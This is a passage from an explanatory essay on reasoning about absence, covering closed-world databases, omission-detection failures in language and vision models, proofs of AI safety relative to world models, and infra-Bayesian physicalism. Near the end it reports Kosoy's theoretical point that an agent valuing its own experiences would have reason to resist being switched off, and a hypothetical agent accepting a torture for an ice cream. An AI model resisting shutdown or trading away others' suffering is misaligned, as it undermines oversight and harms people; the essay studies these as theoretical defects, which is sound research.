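Completion axioms are still of some use here, because they rule out any third thing that is P. They seem better than circumscription for an entry such as "the job applicant speaks French or German", since she may well speak both, and circumscription would rule that out.

The two versions of T differ in the same way as these methods. The entailment version, like the closed-world assumption, treats a positive sentence as false whenever the base doesn't imply it. It was therefore false for the earlier base "there is an electron or there is a positron", which it contradicts just as the closed-world assumption contradicts "p or q". The minimal-world version works like circumscription and allows either particle alone.

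However, circumscription requires someone to choose which predicates to minimise, while outstripping compares everything that two worlds contain. This choice can reverse the result. Suppose a company keeps a table of its childless employees. If we minimise "childless", we infer that every employee who isn't in the table has a child, which adds children to the world instead of excluding them. The closed-world assumption gives the same result, since it counts any basic statement without "not" as positive. Under Chalmers's definition, childlessness is negative whatever word we use for it.

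### A premise about the world and a rule about a record

Suppose the airline introduces a flight from A to C and adds it to the table. We had inferred that there was no such flight, but now that Flight(A, C) is in the database, the rule no longer lets us infer its negation, so we withdraw that conclusion. The new entry doesn't contradict the rule or anything already in the database.

The closed-world assumption and circumscription are non-monotonic, since a conclusion can disappear when we learn something new. Scrutability is monotonic, so adding "there is a ghost" to PQTI doesn't cancel the conclusion that there are no ghosts. If someone who accepts PQTI discovers a ghost, she has to give up T or some other part of the base, because the discovery contradicts PQTI.

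This flexibility can hide mistakes. If the flight from A to C existed all along but nobody had entered it, the database gave a false answer, and no contradiction revealed the error.

In both philosophy and computing, "that's all" can serve as a premise or a rule. A completion axiom, such as "the only flights are from A to B, from B to C and from C to A", is a premise. A new flight contradicts it, so someone has to replace the axiom, much as Chalmers and Jackson restate T when they enlarge the base. A philosopher who rejects ghosts by Ockham's razor could treat "that's all" as a working rule. McCarthy describes the results of circumscription as conjectures that we have all the relevant facts. A program might act on such a conjecture at once, or first look for facts that would overturn it.

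T and the closed-world assumption also differ in scope. The closed-world assumption covers only the predicates in the database, so we can't infer anything about ghosts from the flight table. T excludes even things that the vocabulary of the base can't describe.

### Closing part of the world

Many databases are complete about some things and not others. In *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of a Theory for Locally Closed Databases*, Denecker, Cortés-Calabuig and colleagues describe a computer science department's telephone list that contains every number for the department's members but only some numbers for outside collaborators. Bart Delvaux is a member, and Lien Desmet belongs to the philosophy department. If we ask whether either of them has a number that isn't listed for them, the right answer is "no" for Bart and "unknown" for Lien. The closed-world assumption would give "no" for both,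 and the open-world assumption would give "unknown" for both.

Their solution is a *local* closed-world statement, which says where the list is complete:

∀p ∀t (Member(p) ∧ Telephone(p, t) → Listed(p, t))

In words, if p is a member of the department and t is p's number, then t is in the list under p's name. Denecker and colleagues call the condition "p is a member" a window of expertise. If the window covers everything, we get Reiter's closed-world assumption. A database with no such statements is open-world.

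The window covers everyone who is actually a member, whether or not the database lists them. Suppose the database doesn't mention Eva. If she is a member, she has no telephone number, but if she isn't, she may have one. We can't tell which case applies until we know whether the list of members is also complete.

A local statement is a premise, like T, but it is about how a record relates to part of the world, so it can stay true when the record changes. If Bart gets a new telephone and the department lists the number, "the list is complete for members" is still true. It would be false if Bart had a number that the department didn't list.

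These statements are especially useful when information comes from several sources. In an example that both papers use, each county keeps a database of its car owners, plus some records of people who have moved away. The Bronx database is complete for residents of the Bronx but not for residents of Queens. We could treat the combined records as an open-world knowledge base and add a completeness statement for each county. Cortés-Calabuig and colleagues also allow one statement to cover several sources that contain every relevant fact only when combined.

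The disadvantage is that questions become harder to answer, because a program now has to separate answers that are true in every situation compatible with the database from those true in only some. Denecker and colleagues show that this is intractable in general and develop faster methods that are exact for certain kinds of database and approximate for others.

Planning programs need the same information. Golden's *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* describes XII, a planner for a software agent that works in the Unix operating system. To compress *every* file in a directory, XII needs information that it has found them all. It needs the same kind of information when the goal is for something to be absent. XII stores this as local closed-world information, which also lets it avoid searching again for information it already has.

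### Objects that nobody has listed

A program can estimate how many objects there are instead of assuming that there are no further ones. *BLOG* (Milch, Marthi and colleagues, 2005) introduced a language for probability models in which possible worlds can contain different numbers of objects, with no upper limit. The models can also represent uncertainty about whether two observations are of the same object. For example, a radar operator may not know how many aircraft produced the blips on a screen, or whether two blips came from the same aircraft.

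Ferris, in course slides on *BLOG*, describes an urn with an unknown number of balls, each equally likely to be blue or green. An observer repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back, getting the colour wrong 20 percent of the time. To keep the calculation short, suppose the urn contains either one ball or four, with equal probability, and the observer makes two draws, reporting blue on one and green on the other.

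- If there is one ball, the reports differ only if exactly one of them is wrong. The probability is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.
- If there are four balls, the two draws are of the same ball with probability ¼ and of different balls with probability ¾. Reports on different balls differ half the time. The probability is ¼ × 0.32 + ¾ × 0.5 = 0.455.

The probability that there is only one ball is therefore 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.455), or about 41 percent. If there are four, at least two have never been drawn, so under the model the probability that unseen balls exist is about 59 percent.

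A database with domain closure and unique names would have counted two balls. The probabilistic model instead treats both assumptions as hypotheses that evidence can support or undermine. But it still assumes that the urn contains only balls, and that every ball is blue or green. Such a model can represent uncertainty about how many objects of each kind there are, but only for the kinds its author included.

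### What language models overlook

Large language models (LLMs) learn from text and have no explicit closed-world rule, so researchers have to test how they respond to missing information. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its elements removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. Models scored up to 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missing lines they failed to list and lines they wrongly listed as missing.

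Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average, 71.2, with 95.4 on numbers but only 30.9 on code. Mixtral-8x7B scored 14.7, although it scored perfectly on a test of finding one odd sentence in a text of the same length. Fu and colleagues also *added* lines from Harry Potter to the poems and code and asked three models to find them. The models scored close to 99.5 on poetry and at least 86.2 on code, but their scores were 56.9 percent lower on average when they had to find omissions.

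Fu and colleagues suggest an explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which these models relate each part of a text to other parts. Attention can only pick out text that is present, so it has nothing to pick out where a line is missing. When they put a placeholder wherever they had removed something, scores rose by 35.7 percent on average. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the placeholder also marks exactly where the omission is.

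All of these models are now old. Two studies from August 2026 find a similar asymmetry in harder tasks, which have no complete original to compare with the copy line by line.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested models that check medical notes against consultation transcripts. They took accurate notes and made flawed copies, 293 with a fact removed and 202 with something added or altered. They measured how often a model scored the flawed note below the accurate one, where guessing would give 0.5. Across eight ways of using a GPT-family model, the results were 0.79 to 0.94 for additions and alterations but 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Changing the wording, taking several votes and optimising the prompt automatically did not make the checks usable on single notes.

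The model did better when it listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one was in the note. One version of this method flagged 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of the accurate ones. Another version flagged 24.6 percent and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent. The method replaces "is anything missing?" with a closed list of positive questions, so it can't catch the omission of a fact that isn't on the list. Both versions still missed most omissions.

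Fox and colleagues ran the main tests with the model's reasoning turned off, to reflect the cost limits of real use. They repeated two of the designs with a Gemini-family model that could not run without reasoning, and found the same asymmetry. It scored 0.95 and 0.96 for additions and alterations, but 0.55 and 0.68 for omissions. People may not share this asymmetry. In an earlier study they cite, which used a different task, doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they missed most of both.

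In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a short list of words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". Qwen2.5 models were better at judging whether a given word satisfied the rule than at listing all the words that did. As the models got larger, judging scores rose from 0.60 to 0.77 and listing scores from 0.26 to 0.48. But when the researchers asked for a short program that tested the rule, the same models scored about 0.99. When models reviewed lists for mistakes, they noticed wrongly included items six to seven times as often as omitted ones.

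Reasoning before answering reduced GPT-5.1's gap between judging and listing from 0.259 to 0.008. Reasoning helped less reliably when models had to write tests for code from a prose description, where there was no simple rule to apply. Current models therefore seem to have at least some ability to represent absence, but they do much better when a rule or a list gives them something definite to check.

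### Absence in images

Models that combine images with text have trouble with negation even when the question names the absent thing. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) tested such models on 79,000 examples, including requests for images that contain one object but not another. The models often did no better than chance. In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) put 7,379 two-choice questions to 20 models and found that they did much worse on negated questions than on the originals. As model size increased, performance on the negated questions first fell and then rose.

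*Learning to Detect Cross-Modal Negation* (2026) finds that typical embeddings, the numerical representations these models use, still do not clearly separate negated from affirmative content, which keeps accuracy near chance.

*Absence is Presence* (2026) points out that most tests ask only whether a *named* thing is absent. Noticing an important absence without being asked is a different task. A photograph of a building site may show no helmets, but it also shows no elephants or pianos, and a useful description mentions only the missing helmets. The paper uses safety to decide which absences matter.

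### Hidden objects in video models

An object that moves out of sight is a further test, because a model that treats whatever it can't see as absent will lose track of it. Some researchers want robots to plan using world models, which are systems that predict how a scene will develop. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested one such model, Meta's V-JEPA 2. It has an encoder that represents the visible parts of a video and a predictor that fills in the hidden parts.

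They made pairs of simple animated scenes that differed only inside a hidden region, where a ball either kept moving or vanished. They then checked which scene the predictor's output for that region resembled more. For one of the three sizes of V-JEPA 2 they tested, it was the scene with the ball in 92 percent of cases immediately after the ball disappeared from view, and in none about a quarter of a second later. The other two sizes also lost the ball within 0.3 seconds. The models did somewhat better with balls that had stopped moving. From about half a second on, the three sizes kept these balls in 13 to 41 percent of cases on average, but copying the last visible image would have kept them in 97 or 98 percent.

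Once the box had been closed for half a second, the ball was detectable in the predictor's output in only 2 percent of scenes. The encoder's representation of the scene, however, still included the contents of a closed box after 3.5 seconds.

The test allows only "present" and "absent", with no option for "unknown", and it counts a region filled with background as "absent", so an answer of "absent" doesn't show that V-JEPA 2 infers that the ball is gone. Xie and Alanwar also found a weak trace of the moving ball in the output after the answer had switched to "absent". The result also depended on the test conditions. When they hid 90 percent of the remaining picture, as in the model's original training, one of the three model sizes kept track of the ball for 1.1 seconds.

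After 3,000 steps of training on animated containers, the predictor kept the hidden ball in 100 percent of cases, up from 5 percent. The same training raised one model's score on IntPhys, an established test of intuitive physics, from 84.2 to 93.3 percent. But training without containers also raised that score, so a good result on IntPhys doesn't show that a model keeps track of hidden objects.

*Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much larger training set, with 1.5 million animated clips of objects that pass behind screens, sit in moving containers or collide. In one task, two marked boxes close over different objects and swap places, and the model has to generate a video in which each box opens to reveal the right object. Twenty people compared the output of 14 video models on 300 such problems without knowing which model produced it.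 A model that Zhang and colleagues trained on the clips ranked third overall and first among the four that directly continue a given video. These rankings are relative, so they don't show how often any model produced the right object.

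## Goals that require something to be absent

A checker that overlooks an omission in a medical note is wrong about an absence. An AI system can also have an absence as its *goal*. "Keep a diamond in the vault" requires something to exist, while "make sure that nobody is harmed" requires something not to happen. The difference matters when the system's model of the world turns out to be incomplete.

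### A diamond and a cleaner

Suppose a robot guards a diamond in a vault. A fire starts, and the robot plans to flood the vault with a gas that smothers flames. Its model of the building includes the vault, the diamond, the robot and a security guard upstairs. The model predicts that the diamond will still be in the vault afterwards and that nobody will be harmed.

A richer model adds a cleaner who is working in the vault. The diamond will still be there, but the cleaner will suffocate. Adding a person can make "nobody is harmed" false because that sentence is anti-positive, whereas "there is a diamond in the vault" is positive.

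A richer model might also overturn the first prediction, by showing that the stone is glass or by adding a thief who takes it. But these revisions correct what the old model predicted about an object it already contained. The old model could leave out the cleaner, be right about the vault, the diamond, the robot and the guard, and still be wrong about whether anyone is harmed.

Goals that involve numbers differ in the same way, because a model that may omit things gives only minimum counts. A model containing five diamonds is enough for a robot that has to protect three, but a model containing no injured people shows only that at least zero people are injured, which is true of every building.

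### Three ways to miss a harm

The robot's model could fail to predict the harm to the cleaner for several reasons. The division below separates problems that need different solutions, though it is not standard.

| Problem | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no term for the harm | It includes the cleaner's position but nothing about breathing | A richer vocabulary, or a description detailed enough to imply the harm |
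| The model omits the victim | It covers breathing but doesn't include the cleaner | A search of the vault |
| The system counts the unrecorded as absent | It includes the cleaner, has no entry for injuries, and concludes that there are none | A rule that allows the answer "unknown" |

A missing term doesn't always matter, just as PQI doesn't need the word "kangaroo". A model that describes the cleaner's lungs and blood in enough detail might imply that she suffocates, even without a word for suffocation, and the robot would then only have to infer it. If the model contains only positions, the robot can't infer that she suffocates, however much it reasons.

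A victim missing from the robot's model is harder to notice, because the robot can ask the right question, whether anyone in the vault will suffocate, and find that nobody in its model will. To trust this answer, it needs to know that its model omits nobody. As with T, that could be true without the robot knowing it.

The remaining problem is the use of the closed-world assumption where it is unsafe. We can fix this without learning anything about the cleaner, by changing the answer from "no" to "unknown". But a robot that waits until nothing is unknown will never act, because although it can search the vault for a cleaner, it can't search for every conceivable being that the gas might harm.

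### Proofs of safety

Some researchers hope to *prove* that an AI system will cause no harm. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) describe a framework with three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world.
- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier supplies a proof, which others can check, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

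The verifier proves safety only "relative to the world model". If M is the robot's model and S is "nobody is harmed", the verifier proves "if M, then S". This proof could be flawless even though the robot's plan kills the cleaner, because M falsely implies that the guard is the only person in the building.

We could remove that implication from M, so that M describes the guard without excluding anyone else. M would then be true, and we could still prove that the diamond will be in the vault, as long as M also excludes thieves. But we could no longer prove S, that nobody will be harmed, because that proof needs a premise about everyone there is.

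Critics of this approach doubt that anyone can write a world model accurate enough for proofs about harm to people. A defender can reply that a conservative model needn't be accurate in every detail. For example, M could allow for any number of people in any room that the robot hasn't just searched. The verifier would then correctly reject the plan to flood the vault until the robot has looked inside.

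This helps with missing people, but someone still has to decide which possibilities the model should include. If it includes undetectable people who could be anywhere, the verifier will reject every plan, including doing nothing. If it excludes them, the exclusion is a small that's-all clause, which the proof assumes but does not establish. A proof does at least make such exclusions explicit, so people can examine them.

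### Agents that value computations

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2021, is a mathematical theory of how an ideal agent should reason about a world that contains the agent. It shows what happens when an agent never rules out things it cannot detect. Kosoy explains the theory to Daniel Filan in *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an episode of the podcast AXRP.

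In the standard theory of ideal agents, an agent receives observations and chooses actions, and its goal is defined in terms of these alone. Such an agent can't care about people it never observes. If we told it to minimise the harm it sees, it could succeed by covering its camera. Kosoy wants a theory in which an agent can care about a stranger's suffering, or about paperclips that nobody sees.

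Kosoy and Appel define an agent's goals in terms of computations, so the agent cares only about which programs the universe runs and what those programs output. This avoids a problem with defining goals in terms of physical things. Different theories of physics describe the world in different terms, and the agent doesn't know in advance which theory is right. A goal about paperclips would need a translation into quantum fields, and another for each rival theory.

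On this view, a person's suffering is a computation, and an agent can care about whether the universe runs it. An agent that wants paperclips picks a model of physics in which it can define them, and wants the universe to run a simulation of that physics with many paperclips in it. Kosoy tells Filan that a simulated thing is therefore worth as much as a real one.

It also means that the number of copies doesn't matter. Kosoy asks us to imagine an AI program running on two servers in different rooms, then on two servers side by side, then on one computer that does every step twice to guard against errors. There is no clear point at which two copies become one. She concludes that the universe either runs a program with a certain input or doesn't, and that how often it does so makes no difference.

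This already limits which absences the agent can value. If 80 computers are running exactly the same painful experience, switching off 79 of them achieves nothing by the agent's standards.

### How the bridge transform works

In this theory, a hypothesis is a combined belief about the physical world and the outputs of programs. The bridge transform is the mathematical operation that uses a hypothesis to determine which programs the universe runs. It does this by testing whether the physical world would look different if a program's output were different.

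In *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Ogren (2025) illustrates the test with the product 7 × 9. If nothing in the physical world depends on whether the answer is 63 or 42, then the universe has not computed 7 × 9. In that case, nobody has entered it into a working calculator, worked it out in their head, or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

The test can also give an intermediate result. Suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1, and that a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and with probability 0.2 if it is 1:

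| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| Output 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Output 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Overlap (the smaller number) | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The two possibilities overlap by 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. To that extent, the lamp behaves the same way whatever the program outputs, so the program might not be running. The remaining 0.7 depends on the output, so the bridge transform implies that the universe runs the program with a probability of at least 70 percent.

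An agent that knows its own program can find itself in the world in the same way. Kosoy gave Filan the example of an agent that will raise either its left or its right arm when it sees a red room. A hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room if, under that hypothesis, the world would look different depending on which arm the agent's program selects for that input.

To apply the test, an agent has to consider what would follow from each possible output. If it were already certain of the output, it would have nothing to compare, and the transform would count the program as running. Kosoy and Appel therefore use infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decision they had developed earlier. Instead of the single probability distribution of an ordinary Bayesian agent, an infra-Bayesian agent has a set of distributions and judges each plan by its worst expected result within the set. If the probability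 of a harm ranges from 10 to 30 percent across the set, for instance, the agent plans as if it were 30 percent. Having a range like this instead of a single probability is called Knightian uncertainty.

### Why a program might always be running

In the lamp example, the program runs with a probability of *at least* 70 percent. Because the bridge transform never gives an upper limit, an agent can be certain that a program is running but never that it isn't.

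Kosoy explains that any description of the world might leave out detail. We can describe the same world in terms of tennis balls, bacteria, atoms or quantum fields, and each finer description may reveal programs that the coarser ones didn't show. She tells Filan that something unknown below even the level of quantum fields might encode many suffering people.

Kosoy and Appel want a finer description to narrow down what the agent already believed without contradicting it. If the agent concluded from a description in terms of tennis balls that a certain program wasn't running, a description in terms of atoms could later show that it was. The agent avoids such contradictions by never concluding that a program isn't running.

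The agent is therefore like someone who accepts PQI without T. A philosopher who does this can still think that ghosts are unlikely. But an infra-Bayesian agent judges its plans by the worst case, so leaving open whether anything else exists restricts the goals it can have.

### Running neither and running both

The restriction is the monotonicity principle. It requires that an outcome's *loss*, which measures how bad the outcome is, never increase when the universe runs more programs.

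Kosoy explains the principle with an agent that cares only about two possible experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. R is the program that decides what the agent does after it sees a red room, and G is the corresponding program for a green room. There are four possibilities, and the principle requires:

L(neither) ≥ L(R only) ≥ L(both)

L(neither) ≥ L(G only) ≥ L(both)

Running neither program must therefore be the worst case, and running both must be the best. This ignores the possibility that programs run partially or depend on one another.

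To see the effect on a goal of absence, suppose that the red room is painful and the green room is pleasant. The invented losses in the third column reflect this, so the best outcome should be G without R. The theory represents each possibility by the pairs of outputs (R first) that the physical world leaves open. The second column lists these pairs, assuming that R in fact outputs 0 and G outputs 1. A program runs if its output is the same in all the remaining pairs.

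| Programs running | Pairs left open | Loss we want | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 00, 01, 10, 11 | 2 | 10 |
| R only | 00, 01 | 10 | 10 |
| G only | 01, 11 | 0 | 8 |
| Both | 01 | 8 | 8 |

The fourth column follows from the worst-case rule:

1. Suppose the agent's evidence shows that G is running and gives no sign of R.
2. The agent still can't exclude R, so it has to allow for both "G only" and "both".
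3. The losses we want for these are 0 and 8, and the agent plans for the worse one, 8.
4. If R is definitely running too, the loss is also 8.
5. So the agent gains nothing by preventing R.

In general, the agent evaluates each possibility by the highest loss among it and all those in which the same programs run and others do too. Kosoy and Appel prove that replacing the losses we want with these highest losses doesn't change how the agent evaluates anything. If we wrote down a goal that violates the principle, the agent would behave as if its goal obeyed the principle, so the principle isn't an extra value that they chose to give the agent.

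The agent prefers G *in place of* R, since 8 is less than 10, so it isn't indifferent to everything about R. But it can't prefer "neither" to "R only", or "G only" to "both".

### What the agent cannot want

Let R be a computation that amounts to someone's suffering. Most people want R not to run. But the agent considers it possible that R is running somewhere whatever it does, so this preference never favours one plan over another. Kosoy told Filan that the agent can't have a preference that some program is bad and shouldn't run.

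This is a more serious problem than the robot's difficulty with the cleaner. The robot might wrongly conclude that nobody will be harmed, but it would search the vault if it had doubts. The infra-Bayesian physicalist can never search thoroughly enough, because every search leaves the finer details open. It can still pursue a diamond quite well, since it can make certain that the relevant computation is running.

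Kosoy draws several other strange consequences. The destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome, and creating another world, unconnected to this one, can never make things worse overall. An agent that cares only about its own experiences must regard death as the worst outcome, which gives it a reason to resist being switched off. Kosoy and Appel suggest a definition of such an agent in which only its best-off copy counts, so if one copy has a good life, the agent loses nothing when another suffers.

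#### Kosoy's own view

Kosoy regards this as a real difficulty. In the interview with Filan, she calls the principle "the weirdest and most controversial, unclear thing about the whole framework". She and Appel accept that it seems coherent to have preferences that violate the principle, and that people arguably do have them, since we can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. They suggest four responses, starting with the one they find most plausible:

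- Perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but people are not perfect physicalists. We may need a separate theory for agents who treat their own point of view as special.
- Something is wrong with the mathematics.
- An agent can never be certain that death is the end, because it has never died before. What looks like a preference for death over misery might really be a belief that something better could follow.
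- We should accept the principle and its consequences.

The third response might account for someone who prefers death to misery, but not for someone who wants a stranger's pain to stop and has no view about an afterlife. Kosoy and Appel say that similar reasoning applies to unselfish agents, but that reasoning would have to treat the end of the stranger's pain as the possible beginning of something else.

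A year later, Kosoy still considered the principle the strongest objection to the theory, and every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange. But she thought the theory was the best available account of how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent.

Kosoy and Appel also ask how much harm the principle would do in practice. Suppose an AI system learns what a person values and then pursues the nearest goal that obeys the principle. They argue that the result would probably be close to the best one for that person, except in two kinds of case. First, the system could choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and an even worse future, though something must already have gone badly wrong by that point. Second, it could create several disconnected worlds, some good and some bad, and ignore the bad ones.

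They think a system would usually have no reason to create such worlds, but it might if it serves several people who disagree. It could then create a separate world for each of them. Alice's world might contain things that Bob considers atrocities, and the system would not count these against the plan.

Their defence works best when suffering competes with something the agent values. If a computer could run either a painful simulation or a pleasant one, the agent prefers the pleasant one, just as it prefers G in place of R. But if the only choice is whether to stop the painful simulation, and stopping it frees nothing for other uses, the agent has no reason to stop it. Kosoy and Appel say that the question needs more careful analysis and that they may have overlooked other ways for the system to fail.

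#### A torture and an ice cream

The conflict can also arise without the bridge transform, if an infra-Bayesian agent makes the moral assumption that the badness of torturing perfect copies of a person in exactly the same way grows less than proportionally with the number of copies. For example, it might grow with the square root of that number.

Suppose the agent can give a child an ice cream, but only by creating a new person and torturing them for a hundred years. It reasons as follows:

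1. The agent knows nothing about some parts of the universe, such as the insides of quarks, so it assumes the worst about them.
2. The worst case is that they already contain vast numbers of copies of this very torture, and no copies of the child's ice cream.
3. If there are a million copies of the torture, one more raises the square root from 1,000 to about 1,000.0005.
4. So the extra torture adds almost nothing to the total badness, while the ice cream has its full value.
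5. The agent therefore accepts the offer.

An ordinary Bayesian could make the same moral assumption and still refuse. A large universe may contain copies of anything, but the Bayesian has no reason to expect more copies of the torture than of the ice cream, because the asymmetry comes from assuming the worst.

Kosoy replies that the argument works only if the agent's uncertainty allows for *anything* to be happening somewhere. Infra-Bayesianism alone doesn't require this, but infra-Bayesian physicalism does, because the mathematics then behaves well when the agent moves to a finer description. She conjectures that this good behaviour matters for learning, but nobody has shown that it is necessary.

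Another possible repair would change what the agent treats as the worst case. Random changes to a city usually make it worse, so pessimism about unknown influences is often reasonable. But random changes to a minefield, or to a world carefully designed to cause suffering, would probably make it better. The agent would therefore expect unknown influences to push the world's value towards that of a completely random state, rather than that of the worst possible state. This fits these examples, but it is only a suggestion, and its effect on infra-Bayesianism's proofs is unknown.

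### Removing the principle

Kosoy later proposed changing the definitions to remove the monotonicity principle, and Ogren develops this proposal and proves some of its properties. The proposal keeps the original bridge transform, now called liberal, and adds a further step. The liberal transform allows every account of which programs are running, provided it is compatible with the hypothesis. The new *conservative* transform begins with the accounts in which as few programs as possible run for each physical state. Kosoy describes this as assuming that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must.

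In the lamp example, the liberal transform implies at least a 70 percent probability that the program is running. The conservative transform implies exactly 70 percent, because the other 30 percent gives no reason to think it is running.

The conservative transform excludes unnecessary programs much as the minimal-world version of T excludes angels, although Ogren doesn't make the comparison. Circumscription applied to the predicate "is running" would also exclude unnecessary programs.

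Ogren also restates what counts as an acceptable hypothesis about computations. It has to satisfy two conditions:

- The actual outputs of programs must be among those that the physical world leaves open.
- If the physical world leaves several outputs open, the agent must treat each of them as possibly correct.

The second condition means that the agent can't be sure of a program's output unless the universe runs the program. For example, it can't know that 7 × 9 is 63 if nothing has ever computed it. The condition also means that if one program's output determines whether a second program runs, the first must run too. But neither condition implies that further programs might always be running. The agent can therefore accept a hypothesis on which R is not running. It now acts on the losses we wanted for R and G, so it prefers G without R.

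A goal of absence can even affect how the agent thinks. If suffering is a computation, an agent that simulates a suffering person in full detail causes the suffering it is meant to prevent. AI safety researchers call this mindcrime. Ogren explains that the agent can avoid it by reasoning less precisely. We can tell that an experience would be unpleasant without running the full computation, which is needed only to work out every detail. However, an agent that avoids mindcrime too strictly might be unable to learn what it needs to know. Ogren suggests that it may have to ignore the risk on one trusted computer, which would reintroduce a little of the indifference that the new definitions were meant to remove.

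#### What the change costs

In 2021, Kosoy and Appel considered a similar way to avoid the principle. They called it cheap and expected it to interfere with learning, because new information could then change the agent's beliefs in ways other than narrowing them. Ogren confirms with a simple example that the conservative transform has one form of this defect.

Suppose there is one program, which outputs 1 or 2, and only one possible physical state. At first the agent knows nothing about the output. Then it learns that the output is 1.

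| What the agent knows | Liberal transform | Conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the output | The program may or may not be running | The program is not running |
| The output is 1 | The program is running | The program is running |

The new information settles an open question under the liberal transform but overturns a conclusion under the conservative one. Ogren points out that the conservative transform turns complete ignorance into confidence that the program and the physical world are unconnected. The closed-world assumption is non-monotonic in the same way.

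Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle is still partly true of learning under the new definitions. An agent can learn that a program is running, but it can't learn with confidence that a program is *not* running. This limits what we can prove about how well the agent will do. We can now give it the goal that R not run, but we shouldn't expect a guarantee that it will find out whether it has succeeded.

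How serious this is depends on a theory of learning for these agents that doesn't exist yet. Ogren considers its absence the largest remaining gap in infra-Bayesian physicalism. Such a theory would have to include regret bounds, which are limits on how much worse an agent does than if it had known the truth from the start. Several proofs that apply the framework to quantum mechanics also rely on the monotonicity principle, so someone would have to check whether those results hold without it.

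The conservative transform removes only the programs that a given physical state doesn't require, and it never removes a physical state. This makes it less reckless than the robot's mistake of treating whatever it hasn't recorded as absent. If the robot's hypotheses include a state with a cleaner in the vault, and her suffering is a computation that this state requires, the robot still has a reason to look inside before it releases the gas. It has no such reason if none of its hypotheses includes a state with anyone in the vault.
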